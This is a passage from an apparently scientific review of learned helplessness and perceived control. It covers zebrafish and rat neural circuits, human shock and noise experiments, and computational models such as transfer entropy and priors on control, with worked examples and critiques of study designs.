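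The fish's serotonin neurons may inhibit the futility system while swimming works. Duque Ramirez (2026), in *Serotonergic modulation of noradrenergic circuits involved in futility-induced passivity in larval zebrafish*, reports direct connections from the raphe nucleus to the locus coeruleus. Activity in the locus coeruleus tends to fall when activity in its raphe inputs rises, and the raphe neurons seem to become less active when swimming has no effect. Tests of whether they suppress the noradrenaline neurons are still under way. If they do, zebrafish would have both a signal that actions are failing, as in the original theory, and a signal of success that suppresses passivity, as in the revised one.

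### Several detectors

The spinal cord, the fly and the fish are sensitive to control through different mechanisms, and the fish seem to have at least two, one for failed swims and one for successful ones. A mammal without its prelimbic circuit might therefore still respond to control in some ways. Such a response would not show that the animal still had a general estimate of its control, because the simpler mechanisms each deal with only one kind of movement and one kind of result.

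None of these experiments shows that an animal without a prefrontal cortex computes contingency. The rat experiments have not directly shown that rats do so for shock either. However, rats working for food do respond when only the contingency changes, and the spinal, fly and fish experiments include no comparable test.

### Are the zebrafish helpless?

A defender of the revised theory can reply that a fish pausing for tens of seconds and a rat failing to escape a day later are different phenomena. The pause may help fish save energy before trying again, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fish later failed to escape when they could. Their experiments therefore do not show that rats become passive because they detect futility.

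The difference in timescale does not rule out a shared mechanism, though. In rats, too, the process begins with activity during the shocks, and the lasting effect is a change in how strongly the raphe neurons react. A brief futility signal, repeated over a hundred shocks, might start such a change. The zebrafish circuit can also change for longer periods. Duque, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, found that long after a brief exposure to ketamine, fish were still less likely to give up. Ketamine also protects rats against later inescapable shock, but it acts on so many parts of the brain that this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

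Mammals may well have both a quick response to failed actions and a slower, unlearned passivity. The yoked dogs of 1967 stopped pressing their useless panels during the first session, and this could have had a different cause than their failure to escape the next day. Glia may be involved in mammals as well. *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions* reports that disrupting calcium signals in glia of the lateral habenula made mice stay active longer when challenged.

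The zebrafish findings count against Maier and Seligman's broader claim that nothing in the brain responds specifically to the absence of control, if they mean it to hold for all vertebrates. For mammals the question is open. Maier's group found the locus coeruleus equally active under escapable and inescapable shock, but the noradrenaline neurons that respond to futility in fish lie in the medulla, further back in the brainstem. Chen and colleagues think these neurons correspond to a mammalian cluster called A2. Recording from A2 while rats receive escapable or yoked shock would test whether mammals have a similar signal.

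## How could a brain or a program estimate its control?

Contingency is a simple subtraction once the probabilities are known, but a rat with a wheel has to estimate them from a limited number of shocks and then decide how much evidence of control is enough. Several computational models describe how it could do this, and their equations would work equally well in a brain or a program. Some define control as an improvement in prediction, others as an expectation that actions will be reliable or successful.

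### Predicting with and without one's own actions

*Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for estimating control by comparing two predictive models. An "actor" model predicts the next state of the environment from its present state and the action just taken, while a "spectator" model uses the present state alone. If the actor model predicts better, actions make a difference. Similarly, a driver has to take account of her own hands to predict where a car will go, while a passenger should ignore his and watch the driver's.

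Transfer entropy measures the improvement:

transfer entropy = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

Here S is the present state, A the action and S′ the next state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(S′ | S) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows only the present state, and H(S′ | S, A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the action.

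Suppose the left button turns on a red light 90 percent of the time and a green light otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. If a person presses both equally often, red and green are equally common, so the uncertainty about the colour is 1 bit. For someone who knows which button was pressed, the uncertainty is only 0.469 bits (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1). The transfer entropy is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the buttons had no effect on the colour, knowing which one was pressed would not reduce the uncertainty, and the transfer entropy would be 0.

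In this example, the contingency between the left button and the red light is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Both measures fall to zero when the buttons do nothing, but transfer entropy gives a single figure for any number of actions and outcomes. It also accounts for the circumstances in which someone acts. For example, a weather forecaster doesn't control the rain, but the forecasts correlate closely with later rain because both depend on the earlier weather. Once the spectator model includes that weather, adding the forecasts doesn't improve the prediction of rain.

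A drawback of transfer entropy is that it depends on how much the agent varies its behaviour. If the person presses the left button nine times out of ten, transfer entropy drops from 0.531 to 0.211 bits. If she presses only the left button, it is zero even though the buttons work as before, and she cannot learn what difference her choice of button makes.

Some actions reveal more about control than others. *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 90 people aged 8 to 25 chose coloured planes that flew between three islands. One pilot chose the destination by the plane's colour, while the other followed a fixed route. The game switched pilots without notice, and on each turn only one of the two available planes could reveal who was flying. From the lighthouse, for example, the pink plane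 usually went to the palm-tree island under either pilot, but the green plane usually went to the volcano only if the pilot was following the colours. Older players made better use of these informative choices, while younger ones relied more on evidence from random exploration. Both kinds of evidence come from trying different actions, which a dog lying still in a shuttle box doesn't do.

### Keeping a running estimate

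Calculating transfer entropy exactly would take a long record of events. Ligneul's team approximated it with an estimate that changes after every event:

1. The actor model raises the probability it gives to what just happened, for that state and action, and lowers the alternatives.
2. The spectator model does the same for that state, ignoring the action.
3. The algorithm subtracts the spectator's probability for the event from the actor's, and moves a running average, Ω, part of the way towards the result:

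   Ω ← Ω + k × [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s) − Ω]

   The learning rate k, between 0 and 1, sets how far Ω moves.
4. A threshold and a slope turn Ω into ω, an estimate of control between 0 and 1:

   ω = 1 / (1 + exp[−slope × (Ω − threshold)])

5. To predict the next state, the algorithm gives the actor model a weight of ω and the spectator model a weight of 1 − ω.

With the two lights, a well-trained actor model gives the observed colour a probability of 0.9 on most trials and 0.1 on the rest, while the spectator model always gives it 0.5. The difference is 0.4 on 90 percent of trials and −0.4 on 10 percent, so Ω settles around 0.32. If the slope is 10 and the threshold 0.2, ω is 0.77, and the agent relies mainly on the actor model. If the threshold is 0.4, ω is only 0.31. Two agents with the same experience can therefore differ widely in perceived control because one has a higher threshold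 for evidence.

### Do people make this comparison?

Ligneul's team tested the algorithm with a task in which the states were three shapes and the actions three colours. On each turn, a person saw the current shape in two colours and picked one. Another shape then followed. Under some rules the chosen colour determined the next shape, and under others the current shape did. The rules changed without warning. Every six or seven turns, people predicted which shape would follow each of the two colours. If they gave the same answer for both, they presumably thought the colour made no difference.

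The next shape was about equally predictable whether or not people controlled it. The experiments with rats did not match predictability in this way. The task also had no shocks and no rewards for particular shapes, so people could not use relief or disappointment to judge control.

In the first group of 50 people, the algorithm correctly predicted 72.1 percent of the time whether someone would treat an environment as controllable, compared with 66.5 percent for the actor model alone. The algorithm also did better than two others that estimated control from the actor model's predictions without a separate spectator. People chose more slowly after events that either model had predicted badly, which is further evidence that they were using both.

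People may partly have been recognising familiar rules, which is easier than discovering from scratch that an action works. The instructions had taught them something about the possible rules. One controllable rule was also the only rule that allowed the same shape to appear twice in a row, and people treated it as controllable more often than the other controllable rule (82 percent against 76 percent).

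Another 32 people did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, was higher when the actor model's predictions were worse relative to the spectator model's. These are roughly the regions the rat experiments would suggest. But the activity rose with the actor model's errors and showed no clear relationship with the spectator model's, so these regions may register only the actor model's errors and not compare the two models.

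The team's three main analyses looked for the difference in errors, changes in the control estimate, and patterns of activity that predicted people's judgements. Only the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, appeared in all three, and only at a lenient statistical threshold. The regions involved may depend on the task. *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions* found a similar comparison in the supramarginal gyrus, not in the prefrontal regions, when people had to separate their own influence on a result from another person's.

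The human signal also differs in direction from the one in rats. Prelimbic cells that project to the raphe nucleus are more active when a rat can escape the shock, whereas prefrontal activity in people rose when their actions had less influence than expected. Both findings can be right, because a scanner averages over many cells, but the human result does not confirm the circuit proposed for rats.

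### Shock and the threshold for control

In a third experiment, Ligneul's team gave 54 people mild electric shocks before the shapes task. Half could learn which of six keys would prevent the shock that followed each cue, and the other half were their yoked partners. Nobody received shocks during the shapes task.

The threshold that best fitted people's answers was much higher in the yoked group, by 1.1 standard deviations, so they apparently needed more evidence before they treated the shapes as controllable. They also gave the same prediction for both colours more often, which is a more direct measure, but this difference was less than half as large and only just significant in a one-tailed test. Their predictions were about as accurate as the other group's (61 percent against 65 percent), so a general loss of ability or effort is unlikely to explain the result.

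Ligneul and colleagues conclude that uncontrollable shock biased people against inferring control. But the experiment had no unshocked group for comparison, so it cannot show whether uncontrollable shock raised the threshold for inferring control, as the original theory of helplessness would predict, or having control lowered it. Control may have lowered the threshold because people who had just found the right keys were more inclined to look for effects of their actions.

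### Control as an expectation of reliable actions

Ligneul's algorithm estimates control in the current environment. But an animal in a new environment has to decide what to do before it has any evidence, so it must start with an assumption. In *Psychiatry*, Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008) treat control as a prior belief about how reliable actions are, which an agent updates with what it observes. If an action has produced a certain outcome once, an agent with a high-control prior expects it to do so again, while an agent with a low-control prior thinks almost any outcome could follow.

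A single number, α, expresses the prior. After N uses of an action, of which n produced a particular outcome, the predicted probability of that outcome is:

P(outcome) = [α / (α + N)] × B + n / (α + N)

B is the probability the agent assigned to the outcome before trying the action. A small α means high expected control, because experience quickly outweighs this initial guess.

For example, a slot machine can pay 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, so B is 0.2 for each. In five pulls, it has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times. With α = 1, the predicted probability of another 4 is (1/6) × 0.2 + 3/6 = 0.533. With α = 10, it is (10/15) × 0.2 + 3/15 = 0.333.

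The prior also affects whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose the agent has two pulls left and may use them on the familiar machine or on a new one. The new machine's expected payment is 3 points, slightly less than the familiar one's under either prior. With only one pull left, both agents should therefore choose the familiar machine. With two pulls left, the best choices differ:

| | High-control prior (α = 1) | Low-control prior (α = 10) |
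|---|---|---|
| Expected payment from the familiar machine's next pull | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Expected payment from a new machine that has just paid 5 | 4.00 | 3.18 |
| Expected total if the agent starts with the familiar machine | 6.34 | 6.14 |
| Expected total if the agent starts with the new machine | 6.40 | 6.09 |

The totals assume that the agent makes the better choice on its second pull. If the new machine pays 5, the agent with the high-control prior expects it to keep paying well and can choose it again. If it pays badly, the agent can go back to the familiar one. An agent with the low-control prior would attribute a payout of 5 mostly to luck, so it has little reason to try the new machine.

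Huys and colleagues tested the model with a slot-machine game, using 17 healthy people and 15 with major depression. Those who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they expected their actions to be less reliable. The link was stronger in the second half of the game, when reliable machines had replaced erratic ones. This pattern resembles helplessness, but no comparison group played the reliable machines first, so the experiment does not show that the erratic machines caused the difference.

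### Why reliable actions are not enough

Reliability is only part of control, as Huys and colleagues acknowledge. If every action always leads to the same outcome, the actions are perfectly reliable but the agent controls nothing. An agent may also be able to produce every outcome except the one it cares about, like a rat whose wheel always turns on a lamp but never stops the shock.

Transfer entropy handles the case where all actions have the same outcome, because it is then zero. But the rat with the lamp would still get a positive score for useless influence. To measure control over the shock, the states must be defined by whether the shock is on. An agent can estimate the control that matters to it only if something determines which outcomes matter.

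Influence and success can also affect behaviour differently. In a game from Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026), 93 people used two sliders to keep a third within a target range. During training, some people's sliders had weak, erratic effects on one another. Everyone had good control in the test that followed, but those who had trained with low control adjusted the sliders about 4.6 fewer times per 30-step round than the others. People with a wider target range, which made points easier to win, felt more in control but showed no detectable difference in how often they adjusted the sliders.

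This suggests that earlier influence affected later effort more than easy success did, although Hew and Bramley cite previous work in which reward frequency mattered more. Each person's target range stayed the same from training to test, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of earlier easy success. The low-control sliders were also less predictable as well as less effective, so unpredictability may explain some of the later passivity.

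### A prior about avoiding harm

A prior about success avoids the problem of the lamp because it concerns an outcome that matters to the agent. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) treat this prior as the expected chance that an action will prevent a loss. They gave 279 people two tasks. In one, participants imagined meeting a robber on the way home with their tips, and could hand over the money or pay to fight for it. In the other, they managed a factory and could let a machine break down or pay to attempt a repair. The robber task offered a possible gain, while every result in the factory task was a loss.

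Doing nothing never prevented the loss in either task. The chance that an action would succeed was therefore also its contingency.

People met each robber or machine several times and could learn its particular chance of success. In the model, they start with a belief equivalent to having already seen *a* successes and *b* failures:

expected chance of success = (a + successes) / (a + b + successes + failures)

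Suppose an optimist starts with a = 2 and b = 2, and so expects to succeed 50 percent of the time. A pessimist starts with a = 0.8 and b = 3.2, and expects to succeed 20 percent of the time. In one case from the task, a person carries 100 points and has to pay 45 to fight. The optimist expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 45 = 5 points by fighting, and so fights. The pessimist expects to lose 25 points by fighting, and hands over the points instead.

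Handing over the money adds neither a success nor a failure, so the pessimist's belief does not change. A mistaken expectation of low control can therefore last, because it prevents the actions that would correct it. Even if the pessimist fights once on impulse and wins, the expected chance rises only to 1.8 / 5 = 0.36, which is still too low to make fighting worthwhile. The helpless dogs that gave up again after one successful jump behaved similarly.

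Granwald and colleagues compared a model with one prior for both tasks to a model with a separate prior for each. The single-prior model explained behaviour better overall, and it fit an estimated 58 percent of people better in the first block of trials and 69 percent in the second. This supports the idea that an expectation of control can carry over between situations that look quite different. People's priors were also fairly stable when they were retested about 16 days later.

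The team measured people's existing priors and did not expose anyone to uncontrollable events, so the study does not show that such events make a prior pessimistic. Acting was a gamble in both tasks, so a person's general attitude to risk could look like a belief about success shared across the tasks. The prior's link with mood was weak and inconsistent. More optimistic people reported slightly more positive feelings in two of the three comparisons, and one of those results lost statistical significance when the team excluded three inattentive participants.

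### Weighing innate responses against learned ones

An estimate of control can also determine what kind of response an animal makes. Chicks instinctively walk towards food. When an experimenter rigged a cup of food to retreat as they approached, they struggled to learn that they had to walk away to reach it. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Dorfman and Gershman (2019) propose that the brain gives such innate responses more weight when it infers that actions do not affect outcomes.

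Their model contains two predictors of reward. The Pavlovian predictor learns how often reward follows each cue, whatever the animal does. The instrumental predictor learns how often reward follows each combination of cue and action. They resemble the spectator and actor models, but they predict rewards and not states. The value of an action *a* after a cue *s* is a weighted average:

V(s, a) = w × V_Pavlovian(s, a) + (1 − w) × V_instrumental(s, a)

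The weight w is the estimated probability that the environment is uncontrollable. The instrumental value of pressing a button is the reward that pressing usually brings. The Pavlovian value of pressing is the reward that usually follows the cue, while not pressing has a Pavlovian value of zero. A cue that usually precedes a reward therefore encourages pressing even when pressing is a mistake.

The instrumental predictor can represent everything the Pavlovian one can, but it divides its experience among more combinations, so chance results distort its estimates more easily. If actions make no difference, the simpler Pavlovian predictor is likely to be more accurate. After each outcome, the model updates L, the logarithm of the odds that the environment is uncontrollable. If there was a reward, it divides the Pavlovian predictor's probability of reward by the instrumental predictor's and adds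 the logarithm of the result to L. If there was no reward, it does the same with their probabilities of no reward. The weight is then w = 1 / (1 + e^−L).

Suppose L starts at 0.5, the value Dorfman and Gershman used, so w is about 0.62. Suppose also that the Pavlovian predictor gives reward a probability of 0.5 and the instrumental predictor gives it 0.75. If the reward comes, L changes by log(0.5 / 0.75) = −0.41, and w falls to 0.52. If it doesn't come, L changes by log(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.69, and w rises to 0.77.

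Dorfman and Gershman tested the idea in two online experiments, analysing data from 185 and 129 people. Participants learned to press a key for one coloured shape and not to press for another, and each correct response brought a reward 75 percent of the time. The experimenters used a third shape to vary the amount of control. In the high-control condition, pressing for this shape brought a reward 80 percent of the time. In the low-control condition, pressing and not pressing each brought a reward half the time.

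People were more inclined to press than to refrain in the low-control condition, compared with the high-control condition. The difference was small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations) but appeared in both experiments. *Adolescents flexibly adapt action selection based on controllability inferences* cites other studies that found such a shift in adults.

The experiments used only rewards, so applying the model to shock requires an assumption about the innate response to shock, which is not always passivity. *Safety out of control* describes squirrel monkeys that pulled at a restraint when shocked, and could not suppress this even when pulling brought more shocks. According to the same review, an animal's innate defence depends on the situation, such as whether it can see a way out. Low perceived control could therefore produce frantic activity in one setting and freezing in another.

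### Is default passivity just a low expectation of control?

Each of these models can start with low perceived control:

| Model | How to write the default | What overcomes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ligneul and colleagues | A high threshold | Predictions that include the action keep proving better |
| Huys and colleagues | A large α | An action repeatedly brings the same outcome |
| Granwald and colleagues | A low expected chance of success | Actions succeed |
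| Dorfman and Gershman | A high starting value of L | The instrumental predictor keeps proving better |

If acting has a downside, an agent with a strong enough default assumption that it lacks control stays passive until it gets evidence of control. In Dorfman and Gershman's model, this also requires the innate response to be passive. The resulting passivity resembles what the revised theory of helplessness describes.

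But the raphe account makes different predictions from a low-control prior. Such a prior should make an animal passive from the first shock, whereas dogs and rats struggle at first. A modeller could start with an optimistic prior and lower it as the animal's actions fail, but that would restore the original theory.

The raphe account avoids this problem because passivity depends on exposure as well as control. A minimal version would be:

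passivity = effect of prolonged shock × (1 − strength of the control signal)

Without shock, the first factor is zero, so an animal with no evidence of control still behaves normally. This version can also explain why exciting the raphe nucleus with a drug makes unshocked rats passive, because the drug would mimic the effect of shock. A prior could explain that result only if the drug changed what the rats expected.

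The behavior of female rats is hard to explain with a prior alone. They repeatedly end shocks by turning the wheel, which in Granwald's model should steadily raise their expected chance of success, but they still become passive. The model could fit this result if it did not count success through habit as evidence of control, but it has no such rule. It is also easier to explain why helplessness fades through the raphe neurons, whose autoreceptors recover within three days. A prior changes with evidence, so the model would need an added process of forgetting.

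The two kinds of explanation may describe different parts of one system. The prefrontal cortex and striatum could estimate control, starting from a prior. The raphe nucleus could produce passivity, which a high estimate would suppress. Immunization might then work by raising the prior or by strengthening the pathway to the raphe nucleus.

Huys's model suggests a way to test whether immunization raises a general expectation of control or only quiets the raphe nucleus during stress. An animal that expects its actions to be reliable should learn more from a single result. In the slot-machine example, one payment of 5 raised the expected value of a new machine from 3 to 4 under the high-control prior, but only to 3.18 under the low-control prior. Researchers could give immunized and unshocked rats a series of new levers that deliver different amounts of food. If immunization raises the expectation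 of control, immunized rats should more readily return to a lever that delivered a lot of food once and abandon one that delivered little. If it only quiets the raphe nucleus, they should choose much as unshocked rats do.

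## Does the rat account hold in people?

People feel less helpless when they can end a shock or a noise than when they cannot, and some brain regions that respond to threat are less active. The evidence that the prefrontal cortex produces this difference is mixed, and there is little evidence that control protects people afterwards. Human experiments also do not show whether people become passive by default or because they learn that their actions are useless.

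A complete human version of the rat experiment needs four things:

1. Physically identical stressors for people with and without control, which Baratta and colleagues require before they count a study as evidence about control.
2. A real difference in control between the two groups.
3. A third group without stress, because otherwise a difference could mean either that control helped or that its absence did harm.
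4. A later test on a new task, because helplessness in animals is a failure to escape a different harm afterwards.

Few studies have all four, and their stressors are mild. In the standard procedure, which Levy and colleagues followed, rats receive 100 shocks of 1 milliampere to the tail. People usually receive shocks they have rated as unpleasant but bearable, and they can leave the study. Since rats become passive only after long exposure to strong shock, a failure to make people passive is weak evidence against the rat account.

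### Escaping after uncontrollable stress

Psychologists first repeated the three-group experiment with students in the 1970s, using loud noise. Hew and Bramley cite a 1974 experiment by Hiroto in which inescapable noise led to the same later failures as in dogs. Both theories of helplessness predict such results, so these experiments, like the original, can't show which theory is correct.

A modern version with all four features did not reproduce the failures. In *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*, Meine, Schüler and colleagues (2020) gave two groups shocks and bursts of noise and left a third group unstressed. One of the stressed groups could end the shocks and noise by pressing a key. Everyone then had to escape a stressor by finding safe squares on a grid. The three groups, 80 people in total, escaped about equally often and efficiently.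 The team suspected that control had been too easy, because people with a working key almost always succeeded and so rarely saw what happened when they failed.

In a second experiment with 98 people, those with control had to discover which of three keys worked. This time the groups differed in the grid test, but only after the safe squares moved without warning. The yoked group, who had lacked control, then made more moves per escape, while the others stayed as efficient as before. The yoked group also seemed to escape less often, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

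These people were inefficient rather than passive. This need not contradict the animal results, because rats given uncontrollable shock also failed by moving too much when they had to keep still to escape. Both the people and the rats may have had trouble learning what works. But the second experiment had no unstressed group, so earlier control may have improved performance, rather than lack of control impairing it.

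### Brain responses to shocks that people can stop

*Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* describes an experiment closely modeled on the rats' wheel task. The team scanned 61 pairs of people while they watched two circles drift around a screen. When the circles touched, both members of a pair received a shock and a loud buzz. One member could stop the shock and buzz by pressing a button to turn a virtual wheel, and the required number of presses rose from one to twelve as that person succeeded. The yoked partner received shocks of the same length.

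Two regions clearly responded less in people with control: the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region involved in sustained anxiety, and the front of the insula, a fold of cortex involved in anxiety and emotional awareness. The estimated probability that each responded more strongly without control was about 99 percent or more. The rat account also predicts weaker responses with control in the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray, but the evidence for this was moderate in the amygdala, and the periaqueductal gray showed no clear difference.

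The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers usually compare with the rat's medial prefrontal cortex, showed no clear difference either. The medial frontal gyrus responded more in people with control, but only in an exploratory analysis with a more lenient threshold.

The result in the bed nucleus does not fully fit the rat account. In Maier's model this region sends signals to the dorsal raphe nucleus, and the inputs to that nucleus that researchers have compared in rats were equally active whether or not the rats had control. Predictability may explain some of the human difference. People with control could tell when a shock would end, but their yoked partners could not, because they saw the wheel turn by random amounts. The experiment had no unstressed group and measured only the immediate response to shock.

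*Don't stress, it's under control* (2021) did find a prefrontal difference. Meine (2021) gives the details in *The Modulatory Effect of Control on Stress Responding*. In the scanner, 42 people received electric pulses to the ankle for at least four seconds on each stressful trial. A shape then indicated which button to press. The right button ended the pulses on half of these trials, and on the other half they ended at random. A symbol at the start showed which kind of trial it was.

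The pulses suppressed activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but less so when people could end them (peak Z = 4.78). The insula and amygdala were less active on those trials. When people lacked control, higher prefrontal activity was associated with feeling less helpless. People received slightly more stimulation on controllable trials, which should, if anything, have worked against these results.

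These results resemble the rat findings, but the prefrontal cortex did not have to detect control, because people already knew from the symbol whether they had it and had practised the correct buttons. The team also measured the difference before anyone pressed a button, so it may reflect an expectation of relief. The strength of the connection between the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala did not detectably change with control.

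Prefrontal activity also depended on timing. While people looked at the symbol, before the pulses began, part of the same region was more active if they were about to lack control. In *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Kerr, McLaren and colleagues (2012) had found the reverse in people with a fear of snakes, whose prefrontal activity was higher when they expected to control an unpleasant video. Meine cites another shock experiment in which the region was more active without control, and one in which stress affected the region less only if a threat was both controllable and predictable.

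An experiment by Wang and Delgado is perhaps the closest human parallel to the proposed role of the rat's cortex. People became passive under uncontrollable stress, and those with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more likely to start avoiding the stressor again. This fits the idea that the cortex suppresses passivity, but it is a correlation, whereas in rats researchers silenced and activated the cortex and saw the behaviour change.

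### Feeling in control

In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) separated actual from perceived control in 168 people. Fifty could end shocks and noise by working out which key matched each shape. Another 80 received the same average amount of stimulation, but their keys had no effect, and 38 received no stimulation. The two groups that received stimulation had 45 trials of about nine seconds each, or nearly seven minutes of stimulation, and rated their control five times on a seven-point scale.

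Actual control reduced helplessness during the task but made no detectable difference to changes in depressed mood or anxiety. However, the experiment compared partial control with no control, because even people with working keys chose correctly only 53 percent of the time and rated their control at 3.4 on average, against 2.7 and 2.2 in the two halves of the yoked group.

The team then grouped the 130 stressed people by how their ratings of control changed over time. Perceived control stayed low in 50 people, stayed at a medium level in 52, and rose in 28. Nearly half of the people whose keys didn't work were in the medium or rising groups. The low group felt more helpless than the other two, and its depressed mood increased more than the medium group's. Group membership accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in the change in depressed mood, after the team adjusted for whether people's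 keys worked.

The adjustment does not fully separate perceived from actual control, because some people with working keys barely managed to use them. The eight in the low group chose correctly only 26 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent in the rising group and 63 percent in the medium group, so they felt less control partly because they had less. Analyzing only the yoked people would avoid this problem, since none of them had any control.

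Mood could also influence ratings of control, so it is unclear which affects the other. To change people's beliefs directly, the team told half of the yoked group that they coped with difficulties better than 90 percent of people and asked them to recall past successes. This did not raise their confidence in coping or change their response to stress, so the experiment did not show that believing one has control reduces distress.

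In a later study, *Perceived control as a resilience factor*, Meier, Kollmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who perceive more control respond differently to another kind of stress. They first had 116 men do mental arithmetic and rotate shapes in a scanner while a panel criticised them. On another day, the men received shocks and noise that seemed to depend on their key presses but were uncontrollable. Those who perceived more control on the second day had shown what the team calls more flexible responses on the first, in the hormone cortisol and the back of the insula. A lasting trait could explain this link, but the shock task cannot have caused the earlier responses.

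### Women and men

In the 2025 experiment, control limited the rise in negative mood only in women. Women who could not control the stressor had a larger rise than women who could or women who were not stressed, while the men's groups did not differ detectably. Perceived control followed the same pattern. By contrast, control does not protect female rats from passivity.

One result concerns mood during and just after mild stress and the other concerns later escape from strong shock, so they do not directly contradict each other. Even in female rats, control lowers the hormonal response. Men's mood also worsened less overall, so control had less decline to prevent. The human result is also fragile, because it changed when the team included 11 people it had excluded for extreme scores.

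Meier and colleagues report that men and women in the team's earlier imaging experiment showed similar prefrontal activity in response to control, so those scans give no sign that women fail to engage the relevant cortex. However, the 2026 study included only men, partly because the rat procedure fails in females and the human task had shown gender differences. It cannot show whether perceived control matters more to women's stress responses than to men's.

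### Does control immunize people?

In *The generalization of behavioral control over physical threats to social stressors*, Blythe, Mansueto and colleagues (2023) tested for immunization in a small pilot experiment. Seventeen people could avoid shocks by reacting quickly to a target, while 19 yoked people received shocks at the same times whatever they did. Everyone then spent five minutes expecting to give a speech.

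In a pilot study, people with control noticed that they had it, but having control did not detectably change their later stress, heart rate or brain activity. A smaller, earlier feasibility study by some of the same researchers had found more efficient processing in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex among people who could avoid shocks, but the pilot did not reproduce this result.

The failure is not strong evidence against immunization. With groups of this size, a study can reliably detect only differences of nearly one standard deviation or more. The experience of control was also very brief. The task had 60 trials, people missed about a third of the targets, and a miss led to a shock at most a third of the time, so each person received at most about seven shocks on average. The study also had no unstressed group.

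Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, report a positive result from a much larger sample. Their two studies included 768 adults, 674 of whom played an online game in which they tried to stop a spinning wheel at the right place. Players who felt more in control reported less stress during the game, even after the team adjusted for how difficult players found it and how often they won.

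The second study tested for protection against later stress. Of its 295 participants, 201 played an easy version of the game and 94 watched relaxing videos. They then expected either to give a speech or to do a milder task about a recipe. Stress ratings rose by 12.8 points among the players and 20.6 among the viewers. When people learned that they would not have to do the task, ratings fell by 20.0 points among the players and 13.9 among the viewers.

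This shows that the game helped, but not that control was the reason. Every version of the wheel was controllable, and the team varied the sense of control by changing the difficulty. People who played the easy version also succeeded often and won money. No yoked group received the same wins without earning them, and the team adjusted statistically for difficulty and winning only when analyzing stress during the game. The later difference could have come from pleasure at winning, or from the game leaving people more alert than relaxing videos did.

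The benefit was also no larger in players who risked losing their bonus than in those who could only win. In rats, activating the prefrontal cortex protected against the effects of later shock only if a stressor was present during the activation. If a game with little stress does immunize people, it may do so through a different mechanism than in rats.

Other experiments have found that control affects later tasks, but they have not shown that it protects people from stress. Meier and colleagues cite one in which researchers could tell whether people had had control earlier from patterns of activity in the insula during a second, uncontrollable task. In another, earlier control over shock did not affect working memory, but people's ratings of their control predicted it. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* describes a study using the Stroop task, in which people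 name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Moderate, controllable stress was associated with better performance, and uncontrollable or extreme stress with worse performance.

### Scarce rewards or lack of control?

People may stop trying without judging how much control they have. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, argue that people stop exploring when exploration is rarely rewarded. In their experiments, the frequency of reward predicted helplessness better than perceived control or the average reward did. They explain this with a model in which people base decisions on a small sample of past experiences.

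Suppose each attempt to explore loses the player half a point. In one game, exploring always earns 1 point, and in another it earns 10 points one time in ten. The average reward is 1 point in both games, so exploring is equally worthwhile. But a player of the second game who remembers five random attempts has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of remembering no reward, which would make exploring look like a waste of points.

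This explanation and one based on contingency make different predictions when rewards come often but do not depend on what a person does. Someone who remembers only what followed each attempt will keep trying, because most attempts seem to work, but someone who also tracks what happens when they don't try will learn that the attempts are useless.

In their slider game, Hew and Bramley varied control and reward separately. Players lost 1 point for moving a slider and gained 5 for each step within the target range. Low control during training led to fewer moves later, while the width of the target had no detectable effect, which seems to favour control over reward frequency as the explanation.

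But the team's counts of what each action achieved during training complicate this conclusion. They make it possible to calculate how often a move was followed by a reward:

| | Wide target | Narrow target |
|---|---|---|
| High control | 28% | 17% |
| Low control | 10% | 5% |

Low control made rewarded moves much rarer, more so than the narrow target did. People who had trained with low control may therefore have moved less because their moves had seldom been rewarded, as Teodorescu and Erev would predict. The effect of target width was also uncertain, and could have been almost as large as the effect of control. A game that gave low-control players extra rewards at random, so that their moves were rewarded as often as everyone else's, would separate the effect of low control from the effect of rare rewards.

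The game also used six causal networks, a new one in each round. People identified a correct link only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by guessing, and their accuracy did not help predict how often they moved a slider. Whatever they learned from low control was more general than a belief about a particular slider.

Both studies suggest that people's reports of control are a poor guide to whether they will act. In Hew and Bramley's game, a wide target raised ratings of control by 0.7 points on an 11-point scale and actual control raised them by 0.6, but only actual control detectably changed later behaviour. In Meier's 2025 experiment, perceived control did predict distress. People may judge their control partly by how well things are going. If so, their ratings could track mood better than they track the estimate that guides action.

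Players in Hew and Bramley's study became less active, although the worst that happened to them was losing points. In Maier and Seligman's theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, so that default does not explain why these players became less active. People may also learn to hold back when acting seems pointless, much as the original theory proposed. However, every player had some form of training, so high control may have made players more active, rather than low control making them less active.

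### What still rests on rats

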